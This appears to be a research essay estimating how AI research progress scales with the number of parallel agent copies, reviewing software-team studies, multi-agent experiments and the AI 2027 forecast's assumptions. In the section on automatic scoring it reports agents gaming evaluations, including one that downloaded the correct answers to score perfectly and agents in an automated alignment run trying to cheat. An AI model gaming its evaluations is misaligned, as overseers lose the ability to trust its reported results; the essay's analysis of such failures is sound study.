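Open-source projects record who changed which code and when, so researchers can measure output week by week by counting commits, the batches of changes that individual developers submit. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and counted the commits and the developers who made them in each window. On average, commits rose with the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits, which corresponds to a λ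 above 1.

Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations for why larger groups made more commits per developer. One is that commits trigger other commits, as when a new feature prompts someone to fix its bugs or makes further features possible. The other is statistical: a few developers make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the numbers of commits per developer are unequal enough, the total grows faster than the group even when nobody helps anyone else. The advantage weakened as projects grew, and Sornette and colleagues concluded that it occurs only in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

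Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found the opposite in 2016. They studied fewer projects (58) but about twice as many developers, because they chose popular projects with more than 50 developers each. They measured output by characters changed as well as by commits, and counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply to that study, Maillart and Sornette (2016) report that commits per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75, and characters changed per member fell as team size to the power −0.86. Total output would then grow only as team size to the power 0.25 for commits, or 0.14 for characters.

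Much of that loss comes from counting the many occasional contributors to large projects as team members, not from people getting in each other's way. Scholtes and his co-authors also calculated output per developer active in a given week, and this fell much more slowly, with exponents of −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for characters. The difference between the two sets of exponents is about 0.5 for both measures, which implies that doubling the number of members raised the number active in a given week by only about 40%.

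Maillart and Sornette blamed the disagreement mostly on the choice of projects, since 134 of their 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

| Who counts as the team | Random sample of projects | Large, popular projects |
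|---|---|---|
| Developers active in the same five days | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Everyone active in the last 295 days | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The choice of method affects the results far more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to two technical choices. Sornette and colleagues averaged only those 250-day periods in which the slope was statistically different from zero at the 1% level, which discarded many shallow slopes. Without this filter, the number of projects with diminishing returns rose from 4 to 30. Scholtes's method included the start of each project, when developers often upload a large amount of existing code, which looks like a burst of output from a tiny team. When Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days of every project, the number with increasing returns rose from 29 to 76.

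These corrections closed only about half of the gap. The definition of a team probably explains much of the rest. More developers commit code near a release deadline, and each commits more often, so a five-day count will show increasing returns even if the developers do not help each other. The 295-day count is biased toward decreasing returns because it includes people who have stopped working on the project. Neither method measures how output changes with the number of full-time researchers, which is what a takeoff forecaster wants to know.

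Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) made a more careful attempt in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, though it is not an independent test because Scholtes and Schweitzer are among the co-authors. Almost 60% of the suitable projects they found on GitHub had only two to four developers, so a random sample would contain few large teams. They therefore sampled evenly across ten size bands, which gave them 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They also tried eight measures of output, from commits to code complexity.

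Output per person fell with team size on every measure, with exponents from −0.20 to −0.34, which implies a λ between 0.66 and 0.80. Gote and colleagues then controlled for how many colleagues' code a typical developer edited and what share of edits were to other people's code. With these controls, doubling the team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, which implies a λ between 0.48 and 0.64.

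Forecasters should probably prefer the higher range. People in larger teams tend to edit the code of more colleagues, and developers who do so are more productive on average. Forecasters want the total effect of team growth, and holding constant the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits removes part of it. That number may also be a result of productivity, since anyone who edits a lot of code will touch more people's work. Both ranges count everyone who contributed during a 42-week window, so occasional contributors probably make them too low.

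Extracting the data adds some uncertainty. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software projects, using four programs for reading project histories. The main conclusions of two studies held with all four programs, but the conclusion of the third changed depending on the program.

The evidence from commercial software is no clearer. According to Gut and Goldman, Luigi Lavazza and colleagues analyzed industry projects, measuring output in function points, a count of what the software does for its users. In most cases they could not establish either economies or diseconomies of scale.

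### Where the figure of 0.4 comes from

Discussions of AI takeoff sometimes use 0.4 as a pessimistic value for λ. One forum commenter, explaining why he had chosen it for a thought experiment, described it as about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed that it came from studies of software engineering but did not name one. The open-source studies imply these values:

| People counted | Output counted | Implied λ |
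|---|---|---|
| Active in the same five days | Commits | 1.33 |
| Active in the last 42 weeks | Eight measures, team size alone | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Active in the last 42 weeks | Eight measures, with controls | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Active in the last 295 days | Commits | 0.25 |
| Active in the last 295 days | Characters changed | 0.14 |

The closest of these exponents to 0.4 is 0.48, the bottom of the range that Gote and colleagues found with controls. At 0.4, doubling a team would reduce output per person by 34%, slightly more than their largest estimate of 30%. Brooks's argument implies that output peaks at some team size, so it doesn't yield a fixed exponent. The origin of 0.4 has not been traced, and forecasters should treat it as one person's judgement of a low value. The meta-regression of economic studies found an even lower average, about 0.2.

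### Which losses would AI copies share?

Differences in skill should matter much less for copies. In Cook and colleagues' data, the whole penalty could come from adding junior scientists to a group with a single experienced leader. If so, the exponent would be close to 1 if every recruit were as productive as the leader. This requires the copies to replace the leader too. If a fixed number of human researchers still choose the problems and judge the results, adding copies spreads their attention more thinly, just as adding students does for a professor.

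Part of the increasing returns that Sornette and colleagues reported may come from larger groups being more likely to include an exceptional developer. Running more copies of the same model would not provide this advantage, because the copies are identical.

Human teams also include occasional contributors, who account for more than half of the productivity loss per team member that Scholtes and his co-authors measured. A laboratory can keep a copy working as long as it pays for the computing time. Copies should also avoid most of the lost time that Brooks attributed to training newcomers, because they can learn the code without interrupting a colleague.

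The slowdown from working on other people's code is more likely to persist with AI copies. In the regressions of Gote and colleagues, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of edits to colleagues' code went with about 10% fewer commits per person and 21% fewer lines of code changed. This is a correlation, and difficult projects may cause both. But both developers and AI copies have to work out what someone else's code does before changing it, and avoid breaking whatever depends on it. Copies may find each other's code easier to follow because they would have written it in a similar way. More copies working on one program will still make more conflicting changes, unless they can divide the program into parts that rarely affect each other.

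These studies measure duplicated research less well than any other loss. Two laboratories that reach the same result at about the same time may both publish it, and two developers who try the same fix may both submit commits. A count of papers or commits then records twice the output, even though both groups or developers found the same thing. Duplication can therefore bias exponents from group studies upward as estimates of λ, even where untrained or part-time people bias them downward. Measuring the duplication would require counting a group's distinct findings rather than its publications or edits.

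## Experiments with many AI agents on one problem

Experiments on team size are easier to control with AI agents than with people. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as writing code or looking something up, and reads the result, until it finishes the task. Every agent in a team can be a copy of the same model, so researchers don't have to correct for differences in talent, training or working hours. They can also give the same problem, from the same starting point, to one agent and to a team of eight.

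This makes it possible to estimate λ from time alone. A workforce N times as large should pass through the same series of improvements N^λ times as fast. The fishing-out parameter β cancels, because both teams have to get from the same start to the same result. Hence

λ = log(time one agent needs ÷ time N agents need) ÷ log N

If four agents take half as long as one to reach the same result, λ is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5. Comparing two teams' scores after the same number of hours is less informative, because the last few points on a test are usually harder to gain than the first few.

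Only two of the main experiments from 2025 and 2026 allow this calculation, one of them only roughly. Two others varied the number of agents but reported success rates or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of speed. The developers who ran large groups of agents on real projects each described only one group size, which isn't enough to calculate an exponent.

### Competitions with one, four and eight workers

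The better of the two estimates comes from machine-learning competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that enters past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. Each worker in the system is a Gemini 3.0 Pro agent with its own graphics processor (GPU). A central program keeps a database of every solution so far. When a worker becomes free, the program usually gives it one of the better solutions to improve, and occasionally two to combine.

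They ran the system on thirty competitions for up to 72 hours, three times each, and scored it by the percentage of human entries it would have beaten. One worker reached 56.8 after 24 hours. Four workers reached 56.9 after 3 hours, about eight times as fast, so the exponent is log 8 ÷ log 4, or 1.5. The other rows below use the same arithmetic. Where the smaller team had no matching score, the time is interpolated, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of time.

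| Workers compared | Score of the larger team | Time the smaller team needs | Speedup | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 56.9 after 3 hours | 24 hours | 8 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 8 | 59.9 after 3 hours | about 40 hours | 13 | 1.2 |
| 4 and 8 | 59.9 after 3 hours | about 4.6 hours | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 and 8 | 71.8 after 24 hours | about 27 hours | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 8 | 76.0 after 72 hours | about 65 hours | 0.9 | below 0 |

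An exponent above 1 means that four workers did more than four times the work of one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a lone worker tends to get stuck refining one mediocre approach, while several workers try different changes to the same solution and keep whichever works. Their comparison at equal GPU-hours supports this. Eight workers led one worker by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours and by 7.5 points after 144.

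Going from four workers to eight helped much less, and the gain had disappeared by the third day. However, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. An error of that size could move the exponent of 1.5 to anywhere between 1.0 and 2.1, and it is larger than every measured difference between four workers and eight.

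Fitting a smooth curve to the scores still leaves the exponent uncertain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula in which the score depends on the logarithm of time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of workers. The formula explains 98% of the variation, but after 72 hours it predicts 74.4 for four workers and 78.0 for eight, when the measured scores were 76.5 and 76.0. It also predicts that eight workers reach in 24 hours the score that four reach in 61, which gives an exponent of 1.3, while the raw scores give 0.2 for the same comparison.

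They also found that one part of the formula, which describes the number of workers, carried over from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1, and they suggest that it depends on how the team is organised rather than on the model. If so, a developer could measure λ cheaply with a small team and an older model. But their prediction for eight workers had a typical error of 3.6 points, again more than the difference in question.

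Each worker in this system has its own GPU, so adding workers also adds experiment compute. The exponents therefore apply to a laboratory that expands its researchers and computing power together. A laboratory that adds only copies should expect smaller gains.

### Coding tasks with one to five agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five agents on small programming projects, such as a library of mathematical functions. These projects need little computing power beyond what the agents themselves use, so the results are closer to a pure measurement of λ.

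Every project had twenty parts, and the researchers varied how many depended on each other. In the most parallel version, eighteen parts were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, each needing the one before, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. For each version, Amdahl's law gives the best speedup a team could achieve if coordination took no time.

| Version | Share of work that can run in parallel | Best speedup with five agents | Exponent at that speedup |
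|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Highly serial | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.11 |

The design of the project alone allows an exponent anywhere from 0.11 to 0.79, so a single number from such an experiment mostly reflects how divisible the chosen task was.

The measured speedups were lower still. When the researchers assigned the parts to agents in advance, the median speedup over all runs was 1.36. Because the runs used different team sizes, this gives only a range for the exponent, from 0.19 if the typical team had five agents to 0.44 if it had two. On the highly parallel projects, the typical speedup was 2.19, which gives an exponent of about 0.7 for a team of three and 0.5 for a team of five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell significantly short of Amdahl's limit on those projects, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

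When the agents chose their own parts, the median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently erased each other's changes, rewrote files teammates had already finished, or started a part before the parts it relied on existed. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when someone had assigned the work. Larger teams sent more messages, and agents spent whole rounds talking without completing anything. The one advantage of letting agents choose was that a fast agent could pick up work from a slow one.

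Brooks described the same losses in human teams. Identical weights and instant messages did not prevent them, at least with these models and such loose organization, but a fixed division of labour prevented most of the conflicts.

### More agents or more tokens

Forecasters who raise N to the power λ assume that each of the N copies works at full capacity, so together they process about N times as many tokens as one copy. Some experiments instead give a team the same total token budget as a single agent, so each member gets fewer tokens.

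*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time, while a coordinator with several agents under it succeeded 63% of the time, since different agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at once. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, agents working separately succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent.

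In the planning failures, teams used tokens on unnecessary subtasks. To craft one item, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts it. A team had one agent research the recipe, which takes an instant, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Kim and colleagues report that agents duplicated 41% to 50% of subtasks, although they calculated this from how similar the agents' outputs were, which doesn't exactly measure duplicated work.

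They also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated as equals. These results concern how best to divide a fixed budget. They provide little evidence about λ, because a laboratory that buys thirty times the computing power can run thirty times as many agents without cutting how much each one thinks.

The exponent of 1.724 in their paper describes how the number of turns a team takes grows with its size. It could be mistaken for a λ well above 1, but a larger value is worse because it means the number of turns grows faster as agents are added.

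Extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, a finding that may matter more for forecasts. This result also held up best in the statistical checks. It suggests that better models gain less from teamwork on any fixed benchmark. Research laboratories can move on to harder problems, though, where a single agent would fail often enough for extra agents to help.

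Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, covered the widest range, from 1 to 32 agents building eight web applications. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, while tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose. Beyond that point, another agent added more tokens than the average agent used. The minimum doesn't show that eight agents finish sooner or build better software, because tokens per agent can fall even when extra agents save no time. If the total stayed constant, for example, tokens per agent would halve with every doubling of the team.

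Token use affects λ indirectly, because a laboratory can only run as many copies as its chips allow. In the most serial projects of Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams whose tasks were assigned in advance used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Counting tokens instead of agents gives an exponent of log 1.13 ÷ log 5.8, or about 0.07. If each copy uses more tokens when working in a team, a forecaster who calculates N from the tokens used by a copy working alone will overstate how many copies the laboratory can run.

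### Repeated attempts or divided work

Thirty agents can each try the whole problem or split it between them. Separate attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but they don't speed up any agent's work. The gain also depends on someone recognising the right answer among the thirty.

Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number keeps growing with the team, and in others it levels off. The standard formula for correlated measurements shows how a ceiling arises. If the agents' answers have a correlation of 0.1, thirty answers carry as much information as 7.7 independent ones, and the equivalent number stays below 10 however many agents are added. At thirty agents, λ = 0.6 gives the same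 figure. At three hundred, the correlated agents are equivalent to 9.7 independent ones, whereas λ = 0.6 predicts 31.

One version of the Kaggle experiment tested repeated independent attempts. Eight workers started from scratch every time, without seeing each other's solutions, and the system submitted the best result. After 3 hours they had reached a score of 54.7, which a single worker needs about 18 hours to match. That is a sixfold speedup, so the exponent is log 6 ÷ log 8, or 0.86. After 24 hours they had matched what one worker does in about 72 hours, an exponent of 0.53. By 72 hours their lead over one worker had shrunk to 1.7 points, while eight workers who shared their solutions led by 12.5 points.

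Adding independent attempts at the same problem therefore helps a lot at first and then stops helping, because no agent builds on another's progress. Most real research combines repeated attempts with divided work, so a λ estimated from only one of these could be far off for a laboratory that does both.

Mixing different models could make attempts less alike, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Kim and colleagues tried thirteen mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark. Compared with teams using only the strong model, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower under a coordinator and 2 points higher when the agents worked as peers. Most of the mixed teams included a weaker model, so the results don't separate the benefit of diversity from the harm of lower ability. Copies that are equally strong but trained to think differently might still produce a gain.

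### More code or more research progress

The most impressive demonstrations involve far more work than any of these experiments. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system kernel for three types of processor. That comes to about 50 lines of finished code per session. Without a second run using, say, four agents, we can't tell whether a smaller team would have produced more or less per session, or how much the other twelve agents added.

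Cursor, which makes a code editor, has run much larger groups. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports hundreds of agents working at once on a single project, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. That is roughly a million tokens per line, though a line of code is only about ten tokens. Not all of this is waste, because agents spend most of their tokens reading and they read the same files many times. But the ratio shows that the volume of code is only loosely related to the effort behind it.

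The main difficulty was coordinating the agents. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), a summary of Cursor's account, the agents began as equals. This failed because they became averse to risk and delayed each other with locks, which stop two agents from changing the same thing at once. Cursor replaced this arrangement with a hierarchy. Simon Willison (2026), in a post titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planners and sub-planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. Such a system built a web browser with more than a million lines of code in a week.

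People have built browsers and compilers many times before. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* summarises a review of Carlini's project by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but thought the result looked more like a competent textbook compiler, of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write, than an experimental research compiler. Known designs are easy to divide among agents because the boundaries between the parts are already clear, whereas part of research is finding out what the parts should be.

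Automated alignment research, in which AI agents study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is closer to the work that takeoff forecasts are about. In April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one. They shared findings and code, and the run cost $18,000, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), a secondary account. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for human researchers.

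Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* extended the approach in August 2026 to ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Agents repeatedly proposed training methods and data and tested them against public safety benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on.

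Both projects produced research results, not just more code. But they mainly compared agents with people, not larger groups of agents with smaller ones, so neither gives an exponent. One agent working nine times as long might have found the same methods as the nine did, or it might have hit a dead end in the first week and given up.

### What automatic scoring hides

In nearly all of these experiments, a computer can check the answer within minutes or hours. This makes parallel work far more productive, because the system can start a hundred attempts and discard ninety-nine without anyone reading them.

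Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how much their workers depend on reliable scoring. Their system normally scores every solution on the same hidden data. When they let the workers report their own scores instead, eight workers reached 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one worker with reliable scoring and fewer GPUs. After 72 hours, the eight were at 56.3 and the single worker was at 63.5. The workers' own scores were noisy, so the system kept building on solutions that had scored well by luck.

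Even with a fixed metric, agents can score well without doing good research. On a separate set of twenty research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on eleven, but when the researchers checked the code by hand, they found problems in five of those. In one, the agent had downloaded the correct answers and used them to get a perfect score. The agents in the April alignment run also tried to game their evaluation, and Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them. More copies find flaws in an evaluation faster, so the measured exponent can stay high while the real one falls.

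Open-ended research often has no such score. It may take months to learn whether a new training method still works at a larger scale, or whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. Somebody has to judge the work in the meantime, and copies of the same model share blind spots when judging too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that in safety research, unnoticed errors could add up to overconfident conclusions. If people judge the work instead, their time becomes the serial step that extra copies cannot shorten.

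Estimates from Kaggle contests and programming exercises are therefore probably too high for research at a frontier laboratory, at least for work that is hard to score. They should carry over better to work that can be scored quickly, such as making a training program run faster. However, crude organisation of the agents biases the estimates downward. The self-organised coding teams went from slower than one agent to faster than one as soon as someone divided up the work, and developers have been trying to organise large groups of agents for only a year or two.

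Both exponents also come from teams of no more than eight agents, while takeoff forecasts concern thousands of copies or more. Trammell's proposal to give ever larger groups the same research problem remains the natural next experiment.

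## The values in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Without experiments on thousands of copies, forecasters of a takeoff have to guess what so many would achieve. The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with AI 2027 in April 2025 contains one such guess. It gives no exponent. They judged that thirty times as many researchers would make software progress 3 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. The exponent that turns 30 into 3 is

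ln 3 ÷ ln 30 = 0.32

and the ends of the interval correspond to 0.12 and 0.53.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the 3 by listing what extra researchers could do when experiment compute is scarce. Copies could watch experiments as they run and stop each one as soon as the next looks more useful. They could put thirty times as much thought into designing each experiment, to remove bugs and make sure it tests the right hypothesis. They could analyse the results more thoroughly before choosing what to run next, and they could work on theory or evaluations, which need few expensive experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not put a number on each item, so the 3 is a judgement about the list as a whole.

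### The chain behind a 26-fold speedup

The 3 is one step in estimating the progress multiplier of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that does the whole job of the best human researcher, runs thirty times as fast, and has thirty times as many copies as the company had researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from today's staff and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Range | Basis |
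|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | none given | Informal polls about compute, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many of them | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 | Survey of eight people, adjusted by judgement |
| They are all copies of one another | about 0.5 | about 0.25 to 0.95 | A "wild" guess |
| All four together | 26 | 8 to 139 | Simulation |

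In the first step, someone who works thirty times as fast has a thirtieth of the experiment compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked for evidence on how much this slows researchers down. Six AI safety researchers answered a poll on Slack, and their median estimate was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 0.6 times their current speed. Individual replies ranged from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 0.4 because they thought frontier research depends more on compute than safety research does. Extending this to a thirtyfold cut in compute, they estimated that researchers would work at 22% of normal speed, which gives a net speedup of roughly 7 times (30 × 0.22).

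Without that adjustment, the same calculation gives a speedup of 14. Their arithmetic also contains a small error, since a factor of 0.4 for each tenfold cut gives 26% for a thirtyfold cut, which would make the speedup 7.7. After making the estimate, they remembered that AIs can work around the clock. Lifland would raise the estimate from 7 to about 10 for this reason, and Kokotajlo would keep it at 7.

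They also ran a larger Twitter poll, with 185 answers, but it asked about having ten times more compute. The median answer was a speedup of between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the high end of that range. This is weak evidence about the effect of a cut in compute, because a researcher who cannot use extra chips well may still slow down a lot after losing the ones they have.

For the third step, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Since the real staff already includes some excellent people, they assumed that going from today's mix to a staff who all match the best researcher would capture half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a speedup of 2.5 times (the square root of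 6.25).

The number of copies therefore accounts for a modest part of the total. If the other steps stay at their central values, moving the 3 across its interval raises the multiplier from about 13 to about 52. AI 2027 gives much higher multipliers for later systems, but none of that increase comes from more copies. A "superintelligent" AI researcher gets a multiplier of 250, but by definition it has the same thirtyfold speed and numbers, so the entire tenfold increase comes from better judgement about which experiments to run.

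Whether the loss from lack of diversity belongs in the parallelization penalty is debatable. Including it lowers the copies' net contribution from 3 to about 1.5 and the exponent from 0.32 to 0.12. But the loss would occur even if a laboratory replaced its staff one for one with identical AIs, so it comes partly from replacing different people with the same mind. How much of it grows with the number of copies is unknown.

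### How well the total holds up

Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the chain with two other estimates. In one, they multiplied the estimated gains from each way AI researchers could speed up work, such as catching bugs early or running smaller experiments. One of these was a gain of 2 to 8 times from the better judgement that comes with more researchers, equivalent to an exponent between 0.20 and 0.61. They set aside the product, 417, because it felt too high.

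The other estimate used five interviews, also used by Forethought, that asked how fast AI progress would be with about thirty fast copies of every employee. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times today's pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs. They then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for quality and got 24.

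AI 2027 settles on 25 because its two methods gave 24 and 26, but the methods agree less than this suggests. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who differ from each other, so their estimate should include the same loss of diversity once everyone becomes a copy of the best. That would lower it to about 12. The methods also differ earlier in the calculation. The combined gain from speed and numbers is 10 in the interviews, but 21 in the chain, which multiplies 7 for speed by 3 for numbers. If the 7 is right, the interviews leave only a 1.4-fold gain from thirty times the copies, an exponent of about 0.1. Five interviews can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the gain from numbers is smaller than 3.

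### A combined exponent in disguise

The 0.32 is lower than most of the estimates from software teams, but it reflects more than the parallelization penalty. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that experiments are the bottleneck when they estimated the 3, so the 0.32 already includes the shortage of experiment compute. It therefore corresponds to the combined exponent p, not to λ.

Their first step makes it possible to separate the two. In Forethought's formula, the gains from speed and from copies are 30^α and 30^(λα), so the ratio of their logarithms gives λ:

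λ = ln 3 ÷ ln 7 = 0.56

This is a moderate penalty, close to the 0.5 to 0.6 that economists and Forethought use. The interval for the 3 gives a range of 0.21 to 0.92. The 7 also implies an α of 0.57, slightly above Forethought's 0.5.

The separation depends on Forethought's assumption that thinking can replace experiments at a steady rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland added the copies after the speedup, when experiment compute was already scarce. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the copies add less at this stage than they would have at the start, and λ is higher than 0.56. Multiplying the 0.32 from AI 2027 by a labour weight counts the shortage of experiments twice.

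### The Amdahl's-law objection

Critics of the forecast argued that its multipliers do not account for Amdahl's law. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the argument, if a task takes 10% of researchers' time today and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Collecting data from human workers may be one such task. By this reasoning, a multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of today's work is impossible for AI to speed up, and a multiplier of 250 only if that share is at most 0.4%.

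They reply that the calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But a laboratory with much better experiments could learn more than twice as much from the same number of them. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data that people now supply.

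The reply works for quality, but whether it also works for the number of copies depends on what the extra copies do. Suppose Amdahl's law governed the first step of the chain, so that thirty times the speed gives 7 times the progress because about 11% of the work cannot go any faster. Even infinite labour would then give a speedup of only 8.8, so thirty times the copies, with no parallelization penalty, could multiply progress by at most a further 1.26. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a factor of 3, and even the lower end of their interval is 1.5.

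The gain from copies in AI 2027 must therefore come mostly from choosing and designing better experiments, and only slightly from finishing existing tasks sooner. Their list of uses for extra labour fits this description. But their example in reply to the critics is a single system with superhuman judgement, whereas thirty copies of a researcher all have that researcher's judgement. The copies can think longer, compare proposals and vote, but they will tend to make the same mistakes. No experiment with agents has yet measured how much better thirty copies choose than one when a computer can't score the answer.

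### More copies or faster ones from the same chips

AI 2027 also requires an assumption about λ to determine how the company uses its chips. In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) calculates what a thousand of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could do with a 10-trillion-parameter model.

At one extreme, each chip holds a complete copy of the model, which takes 5 of its 17.8 terabytes of memory. About 11 terabytes are left for the working memory of the AI researchers it serves, enough for 440 of them. The chip has to read about 16 terabytes to produce the next token for all 440, and it can read 720 terabytes a second, so each researcher gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips then run 440,000 researchers. At the other extreme, ten chips share each copy of the model and serve only ten researchers. A thousand chips then run 1,000 researchers, each getting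 1,350 tokens a second if the chips can exchange data quickly enough.

The fast arrangement produces about fifteen times fewer tokens in total. It has 440 times fewer copies, each of which works 30 times as fast. The two are equally good when 440^λ = 30, or

λ = ln 30 ÷ ln 440 = 0.56

The laboratory should prefer fewer, faster copies if λ is below 0.56, and more, slower ones if it is above. The choice depends on λ rather than the combined exponent because a shortage of experiments reduces the value of extra thinking equally, whether it comes from faster copies or more of them. Using the combined exponent of 0.32 would wrongly favour fewer, faster copies by a wide margin.

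Dean speculates that through 2027 there will be a "roughly even preference" for copies and speed, with about 300,000 copies thinking around 20 times as fast as a person. In the first quarter of 2027 the company in the scenario has 4,000 of these chips, so this is 75,000 copies per thousand chips, each producing 230 tokens a second. The table compares the effective effort of this arrangement and the two extremes, with the fast extreme set to 1.

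| λ | 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second | 75,000 copies at 230 | 440,000 copies at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

The middle arrangement beats both extremes for any λ between 0.41 and 0.92. This is because a fivefold increase in speed from the slowest arrangement reduces the number of copies by a factor of a little under six, so total token output falls only slightly, while the next sixfold increase reduces the number of copies by a factor of 75. Dean's "even preference" is a sensible choice for a wide range of penalties, so we can infer from it only that he does not expect a very heavy one. The multiplier chain implies a λ of 0.56, which is well inside the range.

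Dean expects laboratories to move somewhat toward faster copies in 2028, partly because adding copies will bring steadily smaller returns and partly because new hardware will be available. This change amounts to a λ that falls as the number of copies grows.

Dean's split of compute between researchers and experiments points to a lower value for copies than the multiplier chain does. The company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. Dean keeps the researchers' share at 6% because a larger share would produce too much research labour for the available experiments.

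In Forethought's formula, progress is fastest when compute is split between copies and experiments in proportion to their exponents, p and 1 − α. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a poll figure of 0.4 times the speed with a tenth of the compute, which makes the exponent on experiment compute about 0.4. A split of 6 to 14 then implies a p of 0.17, and a split of 6 to 35 implies 0.07. With the chain's p of 0.32, the company should devote more than 40% of this combined compute to researchers, not 15%. Dean describes his usage shares as a best guess, so this may be an oversight, or he may think the last copies add much less than the first.

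### The slow corporation

Imagining the change in reverse is a direct way to test intuitions about these numbers. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three companies that each use a total of 10 million years of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
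| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
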